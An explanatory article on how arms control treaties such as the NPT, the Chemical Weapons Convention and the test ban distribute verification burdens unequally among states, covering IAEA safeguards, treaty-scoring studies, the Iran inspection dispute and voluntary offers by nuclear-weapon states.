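# Unequal Verification Burdens on Great Powers in Arms Control

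## How arms control treaties check compliance, and who inspects whom

Arms control treaties limit or forbid weapons, and many include verification, the procedures by which other states or an international body check that each party is complying. These checks fall far more heavily on some states than on others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and its *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) records 1,375 person-days of inspection in Japan that year and 19 in the United States, although the United States has the larger nuclear industry. (A person-day is one inspector with access to a facility during one day.) The report also lists 292 American facilities that the agency could select for inspection, and 125 Japanese facilities under its checks.

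Japan is subject to more IAEA inspection than the United States mainly because the two states made different commitments. Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1976 as a state without nuclear weapons, and since concluding an agreement with the IAEA in 1977 it has accepted checks on all nuclear material in its territory, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. The gap did not reflect special doubts about Japan, as the IAEA had already reached its most favourable conclusion, that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The United States belongs to the treaty as one of five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which are not obliged to accept any inspections but offer some voluntarily. The IAEA chooses what to inspect from these offers, and its selection of only one American facility in 2018 accounts for part of the gap.

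A state's verification burden is what it must declare, open to inspection, pay for and risk revealing so that others can check its compliance. The size of that burden depends on four things that any verified treaty needs: a rule, a declaration, a way to check the declaration, and a body that judges the result.

### The four parts of a verified treaty

An arms control rule has to concern something that outsiders can observe. States without nuclear weapons promise under the NPT not to acquire them, but inspectors cannot search a whole country for a bomb or a bomb design. Negotiators therefore tied the checks to nuclear material, which every bomb requires. The standard agreements with these states aim at "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in a booklet by the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Diversion means moving material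 out of peaceful use, and a significant quantity is roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb. A state can break its agreement without building anything, by failing to declare material that belongs under the checks or by obstructing the inspectors.

Under the standard agreement, a state declares to the IAEA its imports, exports, stocks and movements of nuclear material and the design of its nuclear facilities. Suppose a fuel plant opens the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should then have 110 tonnes, and if a physical count finds 108, the difference has to be explained. The cause may be innocent, such as measurement error or waste, and the IAEA's job is to work out whether it is. In 2018 the IAEA received 877,373 reports of changes in inventory and 1,293 listings of physical stock. The declarations are meant to commit the state to specific statements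 that an inspector can find to be false.

Inspectors check whether a declaration is correct, with the right amounts and places, and whether it is complete, with no whole stocks or sites left out. Correctness is easier to test. Inspectors visit the declared site, count and measure what is there, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. In 2018 the IAEA verified 13,383 metal seals that its staff had taken off containers and equipment, and reviewed the output of 2,061 surveillance and monitoring systems. It had 276 inspectors worldwide and spent €138.6 million from its regular budget on safeguards, the general name for these checks.

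Completeness is harder to check because it means showing that something is absent. This weakness became clear in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave the IAEA unusually wide powers of inspection and the agency's inspectors uncovered a large weapons programme that Iraq had never declared. After several years of argument about how much new legal authority the agency needed, its member states responded with the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a safeguards agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. Each state decides whether to accept a protocol based on the 1997 model text. By the IAEA's count, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements (those covering all nuclear material in peaceful use) had one in force at the end of 2024.

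The IAEA's conclusions depend on what its inspectors are allowed to see. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful activities. For another 92, it could conclude this only about declared material. For the five nuclear-weapon states, it concluded only that material in the facilities it had selected had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". Nuclear-weapon states may lawfully make such withdrawals, but a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may not withdraw material to make a bomb.

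The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body made up of states, judges whether a state has complied. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes the process. Inspectors report to the agency's Director General, who takes any non-compliance to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to correct the problem and informs the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or, in the extreme case, authorise force. Thirteen of the Board's 35 seats go to the states deemed most advanced in nuclear technology, a criterion that in practice keeps all five nuclear-weapon states on the Board. The same five states hold permanent seats on the Security Council and can veto its decisions.

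North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and gave the IAEA an initial declaration of its nuclear material in 1992. Inspectors' findings did not match the declaration, and the agency concluded that the country was hiding an unknown quantity of plutonium. The IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance in 1993. Ten years later North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear device. Verification worked in the sense that inspectors found evidence of hidden plutonium more than a decade before the test, but governments had to decide how to respond, and they did not prevent the bomb.

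The Board has also found Iraq, Libya, Iran and Syria in non-compliance. All four had promised not to have nuclear weapons, as one would expect, since the five nuclear-weapon states have made few promises to the IAEA that they could break. Those five states still take part in judging the others. France, the United Kingdom and the United States have nuclear weapons and no comprehensive safeguards agreements. When the Board adopted a resolution on Iran's safeguards in June 2025, they and Germany welcomed it in a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), which the UK government published.

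### What the treaties ask of whom

The NPT, in force since 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five members qualify: the United States (first test in 1945), Russia as successor to the Soviet Union (1949), the United Kingdom (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, regardless of the size of its nuclear industry or its power in other respects. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and the IAEA inspects only particular facilities and materials there, under an older type of agreement.

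The two classes of state made different promises under the NPT. Non-nuclear-weapon states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and, in Article III, to accept IAEA safeguards so that others could verify this. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy. The nuclear-weapon states promised not to help others obtain the bomb and, in Article VI, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Of the four parts of a verified treaty, Article VI has only a rule, with no declaration, inspector or judging body. The rule is also loose, because a state can negotiate in good faith for decades without dismantling anything.

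This arrangement is logical because inspectors look for diversion of material to weapons, and looking for it in a country that may lawfully make nuclear weapons would achieve little. The same reasoning applies less well to the side effects of inspection, such as the cost to a plant's operator and the risk to its commercial secrets, which are the same whether or not the government has nuclear weapons.

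The IAEA is older than the NPT and independent of it. It was founded in 1957, following a proposal by President Eisenhower, to promote civilian nuclear energy and ensure its help did not serve military purposes. The NPT's drafters later gave it the job of verification. That is why the IAEA can have agreements with states outside the treaty and has separate types of agreement for the different classes of state.

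The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, sets the same rules for every party, including the United States and Russia. It forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and a state that had stocks when it joined had to declare and destroy them. The convention also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis of arms control data from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, estimates that the OPCW has about 100 inspectors. They check the destruction of stocks and visit chemical plants whose products could go into weapons, and an Executive Council of 41 member states considers doubts about compliance. Since the duties are equal on paper, any inequality has to come from where the plants are, how many of them the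 OPCW can afford to visit, or what national law allows inspectors to do on arrival.

A third treaty, a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, exists only as a proposal. Fissile material here means the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Diplomats have discussed the ban for decades, but the natural forum for it, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, works by consensus and has never agreed on a text. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have already given up producing such material for bombs and accept inspectors, so nearly all the new obligations would fall on the five nuclear-weapon states and the nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. The ban would be the first worldwide agreement to require the nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors to their enrichment and reprocessing plants, where the material is produced.

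### Three ways to watch a state

Treaties also differ in who carries out inspections. Under the NPT and the CWC, international bodies inspect states. Their staff are international civil servants, their findings go to all members, and they give small countries the same protection as large ones. They can still treat members unequally, because member states decide the bodies' rules and budgets.

Two rivals can also inspect each other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The burden in such a treaty tends to be equal because each side expects to undergo whatever inspections it demands of the other. Other states do no inspections and must rely on what the two choose to publish.

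The remaining method is to monitor a state from outside with satellites, seismic sensors and intercepted signals, which treaties call national technical means. This requires no inspectors on the state's territory, and the state only has to refrain from interfering or hiding things. However, only states that can afford the equipment benefit much from this method, and satellites cannot see inside buildings.

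Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted how often these arrangements appear in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two parties, the parties did the inspecting themselves 95% of the time. In treaties with many parties, an institution supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. They suggest this is because two states can organise visits to each other, while hundreds of mutual inspections among many states would be very hard to coordinate, and because a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. All ten clauses in the database that protect national technical means from interference come from two-party treaties, as do all seven prohibitions on concealment.

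In the same count, institutional inspectors use remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. These rates cover mechanisms written into treaties, not how much inspection took place, but they help show where unequal burdens arise. Great powers have usually accepted close inspection by an equal in bilateral treaties. The exceptions appear in multilateral treaties, where great powers would have to submit to an institution alongside everyone else.

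The question of who inspects whom now extends to artificial intelligence. The United States and China, which host the largest AI developers and data centres, agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Some commentaries, including *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express, now call for checks like the IAEA's on the most capable AI systems. A treaty of that kind would have many members, two of them dominant, and its drafters would have to decide whether inspectors may enter American and Chinese data centres on the same terms as anyone else's.

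## What equal verification could mean

A demand that inspectors treat two states on the same terms can mean several things, and a treaty can meet it in one sense but not another. In 1988 the UN General Assembly endorsed 16 principles of verification, which Hinderstein (2003) lists in full in *Principles of Verification*. The principles call for verification "without discrimination" and give all parties to an agreement equal rights to take part in verifying it, but they do not define discrimination. That vagueness probably helped the General Assembly keep renewing them, normally by consensus, since states with very different burdens could all support the wording.

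### Five ways for two states to be unequal

A state's legal obligation is what it has promised to do or not do, and the checks it has promised to accept. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would ban all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force, sets the same obligation for every party. Its opening article, in the Department of Justice Canada's published text, applies to "each State Party" in the same words.

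Coverage is the share of a state's relevant sites and material that inspectors are entitled to check. Under the NPT, inspectors may check all of Japan's peaceful nuclear material, but in the United States they may check only what Washington offers.

Intensity is how much checking inspectors do on whatever the agreement covers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty equalised it with matching teams of resident inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah. Coverage and intensity don't always increase together. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues analysed the same Uppsala data on treaty mechanisms as Andersson Sundén and colleagues and found that international inspectorates tend to get access to broader areas, while states inspecting each other get closer access to particular items.

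A right of refusal is a legal power, under a treaty or domestic law, to keep inspectors out of a place they ask to see. US law, for example, lets the President refuse a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Coverage determines in advance which places are open to inspection, whereas a state can refuse access after inspectors have named a site.

Finally, equal verification could mean that states have equal access to the instruments for detecting cheating by others and to the inspectors' findings. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) requires its secretariat to give every party "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data".

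The test ban comes closer to equality on all five counts than most treaties, so it is a useful case for seeing the limits of equality. Its main instrument is a worldwide network of stations that detect seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 337 facilities in the network. The waves from an explosion cross borders, so no government can exempt a test site from the network by refusing access to it. The treaty organisation pays for the main stations and gives every party its standard reports for free, charging only for extra data that a state requests.

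Satellites and other national technical means proved harder to equalise. *Article IV*, a US commentary on the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that some negotiators wanted to bar states from using such evidence because the states with the most of it would use it in a discriminatory way. The United States opposed the ban and largely won. A state can base a request for an on-site inspection on data from the shared network, its own intelligence, or both. The treaty also promises all parties an "equal right of verification", but the commentary notes that this clause applies only to the international measures. A state with good satellites can therefore build a case for inspection that its neighbours could not.

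States with equal access to data can also differ in how well they understand it. The secretariat has no power to state conclusions about whether a party has complied, so each government must interpret the signals itself, and one with a staff of seismologists will learn more from them. To narrow this gap, the treaty has the secretariat share its analytical techniques on request. It also encourages states to exchange verification technology, though the United States interprets this as not obliging it to hand over anything sensitive.

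The rules on secrets are similarly loose. The treaty lets each party take measures to protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the ban. The commentary describes this as a right to take the measures a state "deems necessary", words that do not appear in the treaty's paragraph. If each state judges for itself what protection requires, its right to shield equipment from inspectors comes closer to a right to refuse the inspection.

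### Five inspections in a large state and a small one

Suppose a treaty covers 400 sites in State A and 10 in State B, and each state hides one violation at one of its sites. Inspectors visit five randomly chosen sites a year in each state and always find a violation if the site they visit has one. Their chance of finding the violation in a year is 5/400, or 1.25%, in A and 5/10, or 50%, in B. To have the same chance in A as in B, they would have to visit 200 sites a year in A.

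Repeated inspections widen the gap. If the inspectors make a new draw of five sites every year for ten years, B has about one chance in a thousand of keeping its secret, while A still has an 88% chance. The burden on individual operators also differs, since a plant manager in B can expect a visit every second year and one in A every 80 years.

Equal numbers of inspections are therefore a poor standard if the aim is to be equally confident in both states. Inspecting an equal share of each state's sites is better. Visiting half the sites in each state means 200 inspections in A and five in B, and the chance of detection is 50% in both. But this result depends on the sites being alike. If A's sites are so large and complicated that inspectors who reach the site with the violation spot it only half the time, inspecting half of A's sites gives a 25% chance of detection, and inspectors would have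 to visit all 400 to match B.

| Standard | Inspections in A | Inspections in B | Chance of detection in A | Chance of detection in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 5 | 5 | 1.25% | 50% |
| Equal rates, sites alike | 200 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Equal rates, A's sites harder to search | 200 | 5 | 25% | 50% |
| Equal chances, A's sites harder to search | 400 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Any of these, if A may exclude the guilty site | any number | 5 | 0% | 50% |

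The last row differs from the others because A, which knows where its violation is, can keep inspectors out of that site. They could then visit the other 399 every year and never find anything. Refusing access is a little suspicious, but if A also excludes 40 innocent sites on grounds of secrecy, inspectors can learn little from any single refusal. They would have to rely on evidence gathered from outside the sites, which again raises the question of who owns the satellites.

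The example makes two questionable assumptions, that inspectors pick sites at random and that each state has a single violation. Real inspectors follow discrepancies in the declarations and tips from governments, which raises the odds of detection in both states, though not necessarily equally. If cheating grew with the size of a country's industry, so that A hid violations at 40 of its 400 sites, five random visits would find at least one of them with a probability of 41%, close to B's 50%. Equal numbers of visits would then be much easier to defend. For nuclear material, however, a single violation is the more realistic assumption, because a bomb takes roughly the same amount of plutonium wherever a state builds it, and a large industry offers more places to divert it from.

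It is debatable whether verification should aim for the same chance of detection in every state. According to a Stimson Center analysis, judgements about whether an agreement is verifiable depend on assumptions about the parties' motives, the military value of cheating and the scope for responding to it. One secret bomb greatly changes the position of a state that had none but adds very little to an arsenal of thousands. On that view, inspectors could accept a lower chance of detection in a state that already has a large arsenal. The counterargument is that a large state can cheat on a large scale, and other governments can do less to it when they find out.

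### Attempts to score treaties

Scholars have tried for decades to compare how intrusive treaties are. Allan Krass's *Verification* (1985), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, set out the main treaties in a table. The table recorded five monitoring techniques, from national technical means to unrestricted on-site inspection, and three procedures for handling disputes. Krass showed that provisions had multiplied over time, but he warned that general propositions are of little use to negotiators of a particular treaty. Raustiala's *Information and International Agreements* (2010) later coded nearly 200 treaties for how they produce and share information about what states do.

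*Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, describes a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817. In April 2026 the centre ran a two-day research sprint in which more than 20 teams worked with the data. One team's paper, *Trust but Quantify* by Miars, Riley and colleagues, gives 31 agreements a Composite Verification Intensity Score from 0 to 100.

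The score combines six variables. The number of verification mechanisms in the agreement and the depth of access that inspectors get carry the most weight, at 2.0 each. Two more have a weight of 1.5: whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or reject them, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. The independence of the inspectors and the provisions on national technical means count for less, because the team regarded these as institutional features that do not directly verify anything. Readers can change the weights in an online tool and see how the rankings change.

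Under the team's own weights, three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, at 58.69, its successor New START at 56.84, and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (JCPOA) followed at 48.82. The Biological Weapons Convention (18.82), the Antarctic Treaty (17.35) and the Seabed Treaty (13.82), which bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, scored lowest. Agreements on high-risk weapons averaged 13.97 points more than the rest, so danger seems to matter. But biological weapons are as dangerous as almost anything on the list and have hardly any verification, while the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights scored 36.47, above the high-risk average.

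Miars and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain the outliers better than danger does. They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks of each other, and they find multilateral verification weaker even for equally dangerous weapons. This explanation is plausible for the three treaties between the superpowers, but it fits the Iran deal poorly, which is the fourth most intrusive agreement in the set and also one of the most lopsided. Iran opened its nuclear programme to inspection in return for relief from sanctions, while the other parties opened nothing comparable.

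That shows the main limit of the score for comparing burdens. It rates a whole treaty rather than what each party undergoes, so it could not register the difference between inspection in Japan and in the United States under the same non-proliferation regime. It also rates what the text provides rather than what inspectors do with it. The CWC authorises challenge inspections, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has taken place. Refusal is one part of one variable, so a right to turn inspectors away lowers a treaty's score by some points, whereas in the example of the two states it reduced the chance of detection to zero.

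The other Uppsala teams used coarser measures. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements into four levels of oversight and finds that nearly 40% have none. It counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. The paper defines its top level as oversight by an independent body with access rights, such as the IAEA, but its examples include the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, whose agreements relied on each side's own satellites. The teams also differ slightly on the underlying data. Chennery and colleagues trace 99 verification mechanisms to 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues trace them to 33.

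Measuring verification by the number of methods can even reverse the result. Moheb (2021) found in an undergraduate thesis, *21st Century Trust Issues*, that multilateral agreements tend to adopt more verification methods as the number of parties grows, although the simple relation between the two numbers was contradictory. This does not necessarily conflict with the Uppsala scores, which show weaker verification in multilateral agreements, because a treaty with a hundred members can easily accumulate many mild procedures, each of which raises the count.

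### Whether equal treatment has to be identical

The example so far assumes that A and B made the same promise. If their promises differ, identical inspections may be pointless. This is the usual defence of the NPT's two classes of state. On this view, equality means that every state undergoes the checks its own promises require. The UN principles are compatible with this, because they hold that the adequacy of verification can only be judged in the context of the particular agreement.

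The opposing view is that the obligations themselves must also be fair. If the strongest states negotiate lighter obligations and then accept lighter checks to match, the outcome is still unequal.

Differences in size raise the same difficulty even when states make identical promises. If A received 200 inspections a year and B received five, A could complain that it bears forty times the burden, but if each received five, B could complain that A could cheat almost freely. Both complaints appeal to equality, and the UN principles do not establish which should prevail. A rule that scales inspections to the number of sites can at least be stated in advance and applied to any state, whatever its power. A right of refusal is harder to defend on those grounds, particularly under the CWC, where every party has made the same promise.

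## Comprehensive safeguards on states without nuclear weapons

Article III of the NPT gives a non-nuclear-weapon state almost no say over what its safeguards cover. The IAEA negotiates each state's agreement from a single model text, INFCIRC/153, published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Under this model, the state accepts checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, including any it controls abroad.

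The model agreement also limits what inspectors can do. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must protect commercial secrets and avoid undue interference with plant operations. If a state objects to an inspector, the agency has to propose someone else, though repeated refusals go to the Board of Governors. Each side pays its own costs, so the state and its companies pay for record-keeping and the agency pays for the inspectors.

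### What the state has to do

A state must first send the IAEA an initial report listing all the nuclear material covered by the agreement, as of the end of the month in which the agreement took effect. It has 30 days to do so. The IAEA uses the report to draw up an inventory, which it checks through ad hoc inspections. The inventory excludes uranium in mines and ore-processing plants. The full procedures begin once the material is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

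The state must also run a national accounting system. The state divides its nuclear industry into "material balance areas", each typically a plant or part of one, where operators can measure all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays. The IAEA takes its own measurements but otherwise relies on these national accounts, so the state does most of the daily work.

The agency also needs design information for each plant, such as its location, capacity, layout and the route material takes through it. It uses this information to decide where to take measurements and put seals and cameras. Under the original rules, a state normally had to provide the information at least 180 days before a plant first received nuclear material. A stricter version, modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the state decides to build.

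Routine inspections then continue for as long as the material stays under safeguards. Inspectors compare the state's reports with the operator's records, verify the material's location and quantity, and look into discrepancies. If the agency considers the state's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may reach places that other inspections do not. In 1993 it asked for one at two suspected waste sites in North Korea, and North Korea refused.

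### One batch in a fuel plant

Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel starts the year with no uranium. On 10 March it receives a shipment that the foreign supplier has measured at 1,500 kg of uranium, enriched to 4%. The plant's own scales show 1,498 kg. By 30 April the state must send the IAEA an inventory change report that identifies the batch, its origin and the date. Inspectors may measure the shipment on arrival.

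The plant turns the uranium into pellets, loads them into fuel assemblies and ships assemblies containing 1,470 kg to a power station. This shipment requires another report. In December the operator stops work, counts what is left and finds 25 kg of scrap and loose pellets. Within 30 days the state sends a material balance report with the following entries.

| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 0 |
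| Received, by the supplier's measurement | +1,500 |
| Shipped | −1,470 |
| Ending book inventory | 30 |
| Difference between supplier's and plant's measurements | −2 |
| Adjusted ending book inventory | 28 |
| Ending physical inventory | 25 |
| Material unaccounted for | 3 |

If the measurements are accurate to about 0.2%, measurement error alone could explain the missing 3 kg. But in a plant handling 1,000 tonnes a year, the same accuracy leaves an uncertainty of two tonnes, containing 80 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is 75 kg of uranium-235, so a large plant's accounts could balance within their margin of error even if enough material for a bomb were missing, though it would need further enrichment. This is one reason the model agreement adds seals and cameras to accounting.

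At the power station, the uranium becomes more sensitive as plutonium builds up in it. Used fuel from ordinary reactors is roughly 1% plutonium, so the batch would eventually contain about 15 kg, and the IAEA counts 8 kg as a significant quantity. Safeguards end only when the agency determines that the material has been consumed or diluted, or has become practically irrecoverable, or when another state takes responsibility for it. A country that stores its used fuel can therefore expect to account for it for decades. Worldwide, the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field and maintained 1,376 cameras in 2023.

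### The Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion

Material balances cover only the material a state declares, so Iraq could carry out secret weapons work at its Tuwaitha nuclear centre and elsewhere while IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha. According to the IAEA, existing agreements allowed some of the measures it adopted in response, but others required the Additional Protocol.

Under the protocol a state declares much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment centrifuges, exports of specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors also gain complementary access, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can wipe surfaces and test the samples for traces of uranium or plutonium. The state may insist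 on managed access to protect secrets but, unlike the United States under its own version of the protocol, has no general right to exclude places on national security grounds.

If a state accepts the protocol, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It does so if it has evaluated all its information about the state and found no sign that declared material has left peaceful use and no sign of undeclared material or activities. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states received this conclusion for 2025, while evaluations continued for another 63 that also had a protocol in force.

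The broader conclusion lets the agency cut routine inspections. A state can use the plutonium in used fuel for a bomb only if it can separate it in a reprocessing plant. Once inspectors are confident that the state has no hidden reprocessing plant, they can check its used fuel less often and rely more on unpredictable visits. For a country with many reactors, accepting wider coverage in exchange for less intensive inspections is a reasonable trade. A country with hardly any nuclear industry has few inspections to cut, so the protocol offers it less.

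The agency now plans its safeguards work state by state. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), its staff map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. Routes of two years or less count as "near term", and those of five years or more as "long term". The agency checks short routes, and those using sensitive material such as separated plutonium, more often and more intensively. By mid-2025 it had applied its revised method to 45 states with the broader conclusion. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

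The IAEA holds that this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". That is fair in that the same method applies to each state, but a technically advanced country will face more inspection than a poorer one with an identical record. The estimates also require judgement. To make them more consistent, experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped the agency define standard times for processing material in an imaginary secret plant. Four of the 13 were nuclear-weapon states (France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the agency has yet to decide how the method would apply to them.

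A state can also miss out on the broader conclusion, the best safeguards result, through no fault of its own. In 2025 the IAEA again could not draw this conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from verifying some declared material. The agency found nothing there that raised a proliferation concern. In effect, Ukraine lost the conclusion because Russia, a nuclear-weapon state, invaded it.

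### Small quantities protocols and submarine fuel

More than half of the states with comprehensive agreements have a small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The original version, from 1974, suspended the duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to carry out verification, so a state could have a comprehensive agreement under which inspectors checked almost nothing.

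The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text, but each state had to agree to the change. In mid-2025, 86 states had the revised version and 13 still had the old one. The agency no longer draws any conclusion about states with the old text. Light checks make sense for a country without a reactor, since there is hardly anything to inspect. The danger is that the protocol stays in force after those conditions change. Saudi Arabia, which has plans for nuclear power, gave up its protocol only in 2024.

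Paragraph 14 of the model agreement offers a different kind of relief, mainly for states with advanced military technology. The NPT prohibits nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered submarines, so a non-nuclear-weapon state may take nuclear material out of safeguards to fuel one. It must inform the IAEA, confirm that this use does not break any peaceful-use promise covering the material, and undertake not to use the material for weapons while it is exempt. The state and the IAEA then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The agency learns the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, but it has no power to approve the military activity and no right to classified information about it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

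No state has yet used the paragraph. Australia may be the first, as it plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. In June 2026 it told the Board that it was consulting the agency about such an arrangement (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026). The American and British navies use highly enriched uranium, and one reactor holds enough for several bombs.

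Australia argues that the existing legal framework provides for these consultations. Its case is low-risk because it has an Additional Protocol in force and plans to receive its reactors as sealed units, which would be hard to open secretly. The worry is about later cases, because paragraph 14 sets no test of a state's record, and a country with its own enrichment plants could invoke it for fuel it made itself. A strict arrangement with Australia, including checks on the sealed units before installation and after removal, would make it easier to demand the same from others. Nuclear-weapon states need no such arrangement, since they can fuel their submarines without telling the IAEA.

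### Iran after the attacks

Iran's dispute with the IAEA began long before the recent wars. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on the morning of 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons.

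The agency estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stock since, and the agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is.

Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law in July 2025, agreed with it on inspection procedures in Cairo in September and cancelled that agreement in November. Newsday reported that by February 2026 Iran had still let inspectors into almost every undamaged facility at least once, but not into the bombed ones. On 2 February Iran wrote to the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. The only site inspectors are known to have visited since then is the Bushehr power station, in June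 and September.

In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a June report to the IAEA Board, Director General Rafael Grossi acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation but maintained that Iran could not suspend its agreement "under any circumstances". The model text supports his position, since it contains no exception for war and keeps an agreement in force for as long as the state belongs to the NPT. It also requires a special report without delay when an unusual incident may have caused a loss of nuclear material, so an attack can add to a state's reporting duties.

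Iran's practical objection is stronger. A full report would reveal where its surviving uranium is, and the model agreement allows the agency to share specific information with the Board when the agency's work requires it. The United States, which bombed the sites, sits on the Board. In November Iran also complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). However, this fear cannot explain the failures the Board identified before the attacks.

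The IAEA drew no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material at several Iranian facilities. It has not accused Iran of diverting that material, but the model agreement lets the Board act when the agency cannot verify that there was no diversion. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The United States was among the sponsors, while Russia and China voted against, which makes action by the Council unlikely. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued in November that blaming his country for the break in monitoring reversed cause and effect, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The agency has proposed that inspectors return in gradual steps,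 and Iran says it will resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions permit.

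## Voluntary-offer safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states

Each of the five nuclear-weapon states accepts inspections through a voluntary-offer agreement, under which its government lists civilian facilities for the IAEA to choose from and keeps the right to withdraw material later. A nuclear-weapon state in Iran's position could therefore lawfully take its uranium out of safeguards, as long as it told the IAEA. Voluntary offers began as a concession to countries that were reluctant to join the NPT.

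### The offers of 1967

The NPT's drafters wanted other industrial countries to give up nuclear weapons and let inspectors into their nuclear plants. Several of these countries, including West Germany and Japan, were building nuclear industries that would compete with American and British firms. They feared that inspectors would interrupt production and learn trade secrets while their competitors in the weapon states went uninspected. Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) recounts that some non-nuclear-weapon states complained of discrimination on these grounds.

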